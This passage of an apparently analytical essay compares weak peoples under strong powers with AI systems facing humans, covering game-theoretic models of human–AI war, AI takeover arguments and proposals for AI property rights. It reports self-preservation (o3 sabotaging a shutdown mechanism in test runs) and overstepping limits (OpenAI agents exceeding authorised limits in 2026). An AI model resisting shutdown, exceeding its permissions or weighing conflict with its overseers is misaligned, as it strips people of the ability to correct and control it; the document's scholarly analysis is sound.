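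Some officials still object. Meena Gupta, who once ran the civil service departments for both tribal affairs and the environment, has challenged the approvals in court. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court said that tribal culture must have constitutional protection and warned against confusing national security with commercial exploitation, according to Hindustan Times' *Great Nicobar project*. It told the High Court in Calcutta, which had set hearings for late November, to decide quickly. Later that month the government argued there that the Nicobarese leaders need not be parties to the case, according to Hindustan Times' *Nicobarese tribal leaders ‘not necessary or proper parties’* (2026).

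The comparison with North Sentinel is imperfect, because the Nicobarese and Shompen have had far more contact with outsiders, and the government denies that it intends to displace them. Gupta may also win. But a regulation and some patrols were enough to protect North Sentinel, where India wanted nothing. The Nicobarese and Shompen live where it wanted a harbour, and their remaining protection depended on a retired official, a few judges and how much the government minded losing in court.

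### Land that settlers wanted

In colonised Australia the land was valuable and many of the people taking it were beyond their government's control. In 1787 Britain instructed its first governor there to have settlers live in "amity and kindness" with the inhabitants and to punish anyone who killed them wantonly. But Britain made no treaty with the inhabitants and recognised no Aboriginal state. When the settler John Batman claimed in 1835 to have bought land from Aboriginal elders near what is now Melbourne, the governor declared the purchase void on the grounds that the land belonged to the Crown.

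Sheep grazing made Australian land worth taking. By 1850 Australia supplied about half of Britain's imported wool, and men known as squatters had driven their flocks far beyond the official limits of settlement. The colonial government could not keep them back, so from 1836 it sold them licences. Grazing was the quickest way to get rich, so squatters had no better use for their effort.

In 1837 a committee of the House of Commons condemned the treatment of native peoples across the empire. In June 1838 stockmen at Myall Creek in New South Wales murdered at least 28 Aboriginal people, and the governor had seven of the killers hanged, although landowners had paid for their defence. Many historians think the hangings mainly taught later killers to hide the evidence. In the 1850s the colonies gained their own parliaments, elected by settlers, and London lost most of its remaining influence. Queensland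 then ran a force of Aboriginal troopers under white officers that killed thousands of people, possibly tens of thousands.

There were at least 300,000 Aboriginal people in 1788, and many estimates are much higher. By the early twentieth century, fewer than about 100,000 remained. Disease caused much of the loss, but researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia have also mapped more than 400 massacres between 1788 and 1930.

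In the Australian case, objection and concern therefore both existed, but mostly among people in London and Sydney. The squatters and police who did the killing judged the consequences for themselves, and few of their neighbours would have thought worse of them. In India, the government that decided to leave the Sentinelese alone also commands the patrol boats, so it can enforce that decision.

Settlers had little interest in the deserts, where sheep could not live, and some Aboriginal families there went on hunting and gathering with little or no outside contact well into the twentieth century. The last known group walked out of the Gibson Desert in 1984. But people were no longer left alone once the government had a use for the empty land. In 1964 officers removed about twenty women and children from the country around the Percival Lakes because a test rocket might land there.

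### A few rulers with machines

The effort of taking something would matter much less to a small group that commanded automated forces. Forcing a town's residents to move would use some electricity and wear its machines a little, so E would be small. The group might still not want most people's possessions, because a few rulers can enjoy only so much. But the people it ruled would live on land it could use for mines or data centres, and few would live anywhere as unattractive as North Sentinel.

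Public objection would weaken most. Between 1939 and 1941 the Nazi government gassed about 70,000 patients from German hospitals and asylums whom it considered useless because they could not work. In August 1941 Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from the pulpit, and three weeks later Hitler ordered a halt. Historians disagree about how much the protests mattered, since the programme had already reached its planned total. But Hitler had just invaded the Soviet Union and did not want to lose Catholic support at home. Doctors went on killing patients less visibly, with drugs and starvation, and at least as many more died by 1945.

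The victims had no leverage, and the objections that counted came from people the regime still needed as soldiers and workers. A government that needed nobody could ignore the bishop and his congregation and would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders. The objections that still counted would come from within the ruling group, perhaps from a ruler's family or a colleague with machines of his own.

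This leaves concern for the weak as the main restraint. A comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* generally agrees with Barnett that trade is more beneficial than war, but it accepts that a sufficiently powerful, unified human agent with no concern for other people would plausibly try to take control of them, possibly with results as bad as extinction. If the agent cares even a little, the outcome is harder to predict.

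### Slight generosity

Some writers think a strong party that cared only a little about everyone else would still provide for them. Paying 8.2 billion people $10,000 a year would cost $82 trillion, about 70 percent of what the world produces today. If machines made output a hundred times larger, the same payments would take 0.7 percent of it. If ten rulers divided that output equally, one of them could fund the payments alone with 7 percent of his share. Most people have some wish to help others, so it would be surprising if none of the ten did.

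Greater capability can also make mild concern enough to restrain a ruler. Suppose he can take ore from a town's mine at a cost of 10 or get it elsewhere at a cost of 30. He saves 20 by robbing the town, so concern worth 5 to him won't stop him. If better machines cut both costs to a tenth, he saves only 2, and the same concern is enough. But machines cannot produce more of everything; there is only one Strait of Malacca, for example. Housing the world's population as densely as Bangladesh would take about 5 percent of the land outside Antarctica, while farming now uses around a third of all land.

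The usual objection is that competition would eliminate generous rulers, because those who spent nothing on the poor would grow faster. This would happen slowly, since the cost of keeping people well would become a smaller share of a generous ruler's fortune as it grew. Defenders of the argument add that a generous ruler with weapons nobody could stop would be safe from the others, much as North Korea's nuclear weapons deter the far stronger United States. He could also threaten to retaliate if they harmed ordinary people, but he would then have to risk his own destruction for people who could do nothing for him. If there were only one ruler, nobody could make such a threat.

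Generosity has a mixed record so far. The American programme against HIV abroad, which began in 2003, has saved an estimated 25 million lives, mostly in Africa, although the patients could not demand it. Slight generosity can evidently do an enormous amount of good. Yet in 2024 the governments of rich countries gave only about 0.33 percent of national income in aid, while some 800 million people lived on less than three dollars a day. The patients were also unable to stop the Trump administration from cancelling most of the American aid agency's programmes within a few weeks in 2025 and closing the agency that summer.

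A ruler also decides who counts as a citizen. Kuwait has given its citizens generous benefits, but roughly 100,000 stateless residents, known as the Bidoon, have never had the same benefits. After the emir suspended parliament in 2024, the government stripped tens of thousands of people of their citizenship. And a ruler decides what is good for the people he helps. A national inquiry reported in 1997 that Australian governments had taken between one in ten and one in three Aboriginal children from their families from about 1910 to 1970. Many of the officials thought they were helping the children.

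If a ruler had to give up very little to be kind, he would also have to give up very little to be cruel. One who slightly enjoyed having others beneath him could indulge that, and the argument gives no reason to think that slight kindness is more common than slight malice among people who seize power.

The generosity would also have to last. If each change of ruler had a 95 percent chance of bringing in a generous enough one, the chance of getting twenty in a row would be about 36 percent. A generous ruler might build a guaranteed income into the machines that enforced his rule, so that his successors could not remove it, but a stingy or cruel ruler could make his own arrangements permanent in the same way.

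### An AI system with its own goals

An AI system might leave people alone because it wants nothing they have, but one with goals that nothing can satisfy would have a use for almost anything. While people could still fight back, having better uses for its effort would restrain it more reliably. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* points out that classic arguments about AI risk lean heavily on the assumption that an AI could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. If it could not, it would lose a lot by trying and failing, so waiting or trading might look better. This restraint weakens as the AI grows stronger and would be almost gone once it had won. The AI would have no public of its own to object, so any objections would have to come from other AI systems.

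The most disputed point is whether such a system would care about people. Barnett thought in 2024 that it probably would. After dozens of hours testing GPT-4, released in 2023, he judged it more law-abiding and ethical than a large fraction of humans. He expected people to align a slightly smarter model, use it to help align the next, and so on. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that by this reasoning a chain of models starting with the much weaker GPT-2 should have been able to supervise GPT-4, and that experiments with this kind of chain had mostly failed.

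The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, like Mohseni, argues that an AI that cared nothing for people would not spare them even if doing so took almost no resources. Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, but an AI that wanted as much energy as possible would still gain by taking it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, thinks an AI might well pick up a trace of concern for people in training, and that this might be enough to keep them alive, though many could still die while it was taking control.

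A strong party that cares only a little about a weak one might not pay it much attention. Outlook Business' *American Arrested for Trespassing on North Sentinel Island* reports that a British expedition kidnapped some of the islanders in 1880, and that the adults fell ill and died in Port Blair. Maurice Portman, the officer in charge, had wanted to win the islanders' friendship. He sent the surviving children home with presents, but they may also have carried back the disease that killed the adults.

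## AI systems as the weak party

The people of North Sentinel have little to defend themselves with, but they live on their own island, whereas an AI actor would have no territory, population or army. Companies own today's models and control the computers that run them. Nearly all of these systems act on somebody's orders, so an AI actor with goals of its own is still largely hypothetical. Such an actor would still have some advantages over a weak person, because it would not age, anyone with its weights could copy it, and it could act as thousands of agents at once.

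### Copying and what it needs

Spinoza thought a state was safer than a person partly because it does not grow old. France replaces its soldiers and officials as they retire and remains the same state. An AI model lasts in a similar way. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with that file and suitable computers can run the model. If one machine fails, another can take over.

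Copying therefore does well on the first questions of the transfer test. The ability to replace all its parts protects a state, and an AI system can do this faster than any state. Suppose ten people in different countries each hold a copy, and each has an even chance of deleting it this year. If they decide independently, the chance of losing every copy is about one in a thousand. But if one company holds all ten, a single decision can delete them, and the chance could be one in two.

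A state's population also renews itself, because people have children who grow up to pay taxes and join the police, whereas a new copy of a model does not come with a computer to run it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, compare weights in a folder to DNA in a test tube, because weights can do nothing until somebody runs them. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it takes a steady supply of electricity and a server that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Copying makes it easy for an AI system to continue to exist, but it can act only while somebody provides the hardware and power.

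An AI system might get these in exchange for work, but copying also weakens its bargaining position. In Mohseni's model, identical suppliers undercut one another, and copies of an AI system are identical suppliers. The owner can also train a better model to replace the system, whereas France cannot replace Luxembourg with a more agreeable state. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 percent is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with an overlap of 80 percent.

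Customers can keep a model running for a while. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so much that the company brought it back within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

### How many AI actors there are

It is easy to check whether Luxembourg still exists. For an AI system, one first has to decide what would have to survive.

Arbel and his co-authors begin with a story set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and gives small jobs to a cluster of cheap agents. Three months later the FBI comes to his door, because his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which AI approved the connection. The number of AI actors involved would differ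 depending on whether one counted by model, by copy or by shared purpose.

The paper separates the problem of "thin" identity, which is linking what an AI did to a responsible human, from the problem of "thick" identity, which is sorting AI systems into agents that each have stable goals of their own. The systems don't have to be conscious for this purpose, as long as they behave as if they were pursuing goals.

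Thick identity matters because punishment has to reach whoever made the decision. The paper gives the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Nobody can tell them apart, and Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty does not care about Anna, she has no reason to behave. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and the only way to deter them is to punish both. The law should therefore treat the twins as two agents when Betty does not care about Anna, and as one when they share a goal. Copies of a model could be like either pair. If a user tells one copy to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen, both copies might be satisfied if the user takes either trip, or they might compete for the user's money.

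What survival means depends on the answer:

| What counts as the AI actor | What would end it | Would keeping the weights save it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model | Losing every copy of the weights | Yes |
| One running agent, with its memories | Stopping it for good or erasing its memory | Only if somebody also keeps its memory and restarts it |
| All the agents that share a goal | Leaving none of them able to pursue it | Only if somebody runs the model with that goal |
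| A company that AI systems run | Bankruptcy or dissolution | No, but the company could continue with another model |

There is a little evidence of what current models treat as their own survival. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak, because a change of wording can also change how a model interprets its task.

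The answer also affects whether anyone can rely on an AI system's promises. Britain paid off the last of its First World War bonds in 2015, long after the ministers who issued them had died. Lenders could trust the British state because it would still exist and want to borrow. An agent that stops running after an hour cannot offer that assurance. If each copy has its own goals, one copy's promise does not bind the others. If all the copies share a goal, a promise might bind them all, but threatening one copy would not make the others keep it.

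To solve this problem, Arbel and his co-authors propose a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. An AI manager would hold a digital key and could give other agents limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. Whatever an agent did with these powers would legally be the company's act, so a manager that trusted the wrong agent could lose the money that paid for its own computing. They expect managers to share full control only with systems that have the same goals, and badly run companies to go bankrupt. Each surviving company would then behave like a single agent, and nobody would have to count the AI systems inside it.

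An A-corp would give an AI system something like a state's ability to outlast its members and honour old debts. The system still could not govern itself, because the human owners could pay themselves all the money and close the company. The paper suggests that owners of a profitable A-corp might prefer to let its AI systems spend some of the money on the systems' own goals. Bankruptcy also does little to deter an agent that needs nothing after today.

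### Why bargaining may fail

An AI actor that people can identify might still be unable to make peace with them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applies a standard theory of war to AI systems with roughly human abilities and goals that conflict with people's. He notes that the theory does not apply when one side is vastly stronger, as when a person steps on an anthill.

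In this theory, two sides compete for a stock of resources, and a war would destroy part of it. Suppose the stock is 1 and war would destroy 0.2, leaving 0.8 for the winner. If humans have a 70 percent chance of winning, the expected value of war is 0.56 for them and 0.24 for the AI. Any peaceful division that gives humans between 0.56 and 0.76 is better for both sides. Wars happen when the two sides disagree about who would win, or when they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain.

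If humans put their chance of winning at 90 percent and the AI puts its own at 50 percent, humans will want at least 0.72 and the AI at least 0.4. These add up to 1.12, so no division will satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI systems. Nobody can convert an AI's test scores into a chance of victory, there are no earlier wars to learn from, and neither side may understand how the other reasons. Each side would also have a reason to bluff. Some people may be sure of winning because they are certain that machines can never be more than servants. At these numbers, they will want at least 0.8, which rules out a deal with any AI that puts its own chance above 25 percent.

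France and Luxembourg do not have this problem, because both know who would win a war between them. The problem should also be rare between people and a plainly weak AI system, provided the system cannot hide what it can do.

Power shifts are a greater danger to a weak AI actor. Suppose that humans and an AI are dividing something worth 1 each year, and that a war would reduce it to 0.8 in both years, all of which would go to the winner. Humans have a 90 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 50 percent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.44, to them. If they don't fight, the AI can offer them at most 1 this year, and next year it would need to offer only 0.4, because that is all war would then be worth to them. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.4, so humans attack. Both sides would do better if humans got 0.9 in each year, but the AI would have no reason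 to keep this promise once it had grown stronger.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such a shift in power. AI systems improve as developers train them with more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may come to improve themselves. He also cites Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons. Some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that agreed to an off switch would become weaker, and one that won the right to improve itself would become stronger.

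The comparison with small states fails most clearly for AI systems. Luxembourg's weakness reassures France because nobody expects Luxembourg to become France's equal. An AI system's weakness may be temporary, which would give a stronger party a reason to attack while it still can. Hobbes called this motive diffidence, and it could lead to an attack on an AI system that has done nothing hostile.

Goldstein's third problem is that AI and humans might fail to limit a war once it started. He borrows the idea of focal points from the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that enemies often hold back at some obvious line, such as a river or the first use of nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to do so. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight without limits. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3.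 So a side should expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

The usual limits on whom to attack may mean little to an AI system. Human armies can spare each other's civilians, but an AI might have none for its enemy to spare in return. Its data centres might be in cities, so people could not attack it without killing their neighbours.

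### A territory or a vote

Goldstein's remedies include better measurement of what AI systems can do, limits on how fast they improve, and efforts to make them more like people. The most unusual is to give AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. A border would give both sides a line to respect, and any war might be fought over the border instead of everywhere. He also considers making AI systems citizens of existing countries, so that they would identify with those countries, or creating a democratic AI state. He bases these ideas on the finding that democracies almost never go to war with one another.

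Territory would give an AI actor several things it lacks by the transfer test. But a state in Antarctica would at first depend on ships for chips and probably for fuel, and governments could stop the ships. It might resemble the Transkei, which lasted only as long as the government that created it wanted it to. If the Antarctic state learned to make its own chips and power, it would be much safer, but people would then have helped cause the power shift that Goldstein fears. The proposal could make a war both easier to limit and more likely.

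Citizenship would keep AI systems inside a common government, so it does not depend on the survival of weak states. It would require an answer to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's question about the votes of a person who can split into copies. The evidence on democracies comes from human voters, who pay taxes for wars and lose children in them, and an AI electorate might do neither.

### Contracts and property

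A weak state has no government above it, whereas an AI system is subject to governments that side with its owner. The owner may copy, alter or delete the system, and the police would help the owner if the system resisted. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, nonetheless call the system's position a "state of nature" because the law gives it no rights.

They describe the likely result as a prisoner's dilemma. Humans and AI systems can each leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disable the other side permanently. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

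Punishing AI systems for breaking the law would not change this, because a system that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose. Salib and Goldstein think a legal right not to be shut down would probably fail too. It helps the AI only at people's expense, so people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI systems grew more capable. They propose instead giving AI systems the basic private rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. People might then give an AI system computing time for its own projects in return for a cancer drug. Both sides would benefit from such exchanges and would lose them if either attacked.

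Suppose trade is worth 100 a year to each side, and each values a gain next year at 96 percent of the same gain now. All trade from this year on is then worth 100/(1 − 0.96), or 2,500. This raises the value of leaving the other side alone to 5,500, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. If the sides are less patient and value next year's gain at 90 percent, trade is worth only 1,000 and a successful attack is still worth more. Even in the patient case, a side that expects an attack does better to attack too, because otherwise it gets nothing. Trade can make peace stable, but both sides still have to trust each other enough to begin.

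The argument is strongest when the two sides are evenly matched. Salib and Goldstein limit it to "moderate-power" systems, which have some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal by trying. They class today's systems as low-power because people can turn them off. A low-power system has no attack to give up in exchange for rights, so the case for granting them depends on whether people gain more by trading with it than by taking what it makes. Its owner already receives everything it produces, but might let it keep some if that made it work better, much as Thompson's patient ruler leaves his subjects enough to stay productive.

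Trade would also make AI systems richer and perhaps more powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that where the rights make a difference, they should on balance make AI systems less dangerous, and that a system with property has something a court can take away. But if people expect trade to shift the balance of power, they have a reason to attack early, on Goldstein's own account of war. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite trading heavily with each other.

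People may also have little reason to trade with an old system when a newer one offers better terms. The model treats all AI systems as one party, but a company could retire one system and sign contracts with its successor. Property rights would help the old system only if it had saved enough to buy its own computing power and courts let it keep the money.

### What law and developers offer now

Several US states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies legal personhood to AI, animals and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, on a list that also covers plants, bodies of water and the weather. The Idaho and Utah lists suggest that legislators were at least as concerned about personhood for nature as for AI.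 The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and critics warned that manufacturers could use it to escape liability. The Parliament had dropped the idea by 2020.

These laws may not rule out an A-corp, since the legal person would be the company, not the AI running it. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise organisations that govern themselves partly through software. But Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

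The law is stricter about exit. A refugee has at least a legal right to leave his country, but a 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models to assess the risk that a model will evade their control, which it lists among the catastrophic risks. An AI system that moved itself to another owner's computers would be doing roughly what the French Protestants did when they left for Brandenburg. The law treats this as an emergency, which is a reasonable precaution given what a hostile system might do.

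Some protection comes from developers instead. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, though it did not promise to act on those preferences. Arbel and his co-authors report that one reason for the commitment was the risk that models would resist being shut down. They point out that the promise can reassure a model only if it wants to preserve its weights. An agent that cares about finishing its current task gains nothing from having its weights stored.

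The commitment secures the lowest of the three levels of survival. Keeping it costs Anthropic little, so even slight concern for its models would be enough reason to do so. But no retired model could sue if Anthropic changed its mind, and if the company went bankrupt, it might sell the weights. Publishing a model's weights, as Meta and Alibaba have done, makes this level of survival more secure, because thousands of people then hold copies that no company can recall.

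### An episode from July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI exceeded their authorised limits, and the company then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

The episode shows that AI systems do not need territory, legal rights or an army to act against the wishes of the people responsible for them. It also fits the view that today's systems are the weak party. OpenAI did not have to bargain with the agents, because they depended on computers it controlled. OpenAI had customers and regulators to consider, but none of them had promised to defend the agents, as Luxembourg's allies had promised to defend Luxembourg.

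Past containment is much weaker evidence about how a more capable system would fare. It worked on agents that people had discovered and whose computers they could still control, and a stronger system might avoid discovery, control, or both. The public record of incidents is also incomplete, like the older lists of states, in a way that favours the developers. It leaves out any AI system that nobody has noticed, so containment may look more reliable than it is.

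The episode also does not show whether rights or promises would have changed what the agents did. They had no property to lose and no contract to honour, so the episode does not test Salib and Goldstein's proposal. To learn whether an AI system will keep a bargain, somebody would have to offer it one while people could still cope if it broke the agreement.
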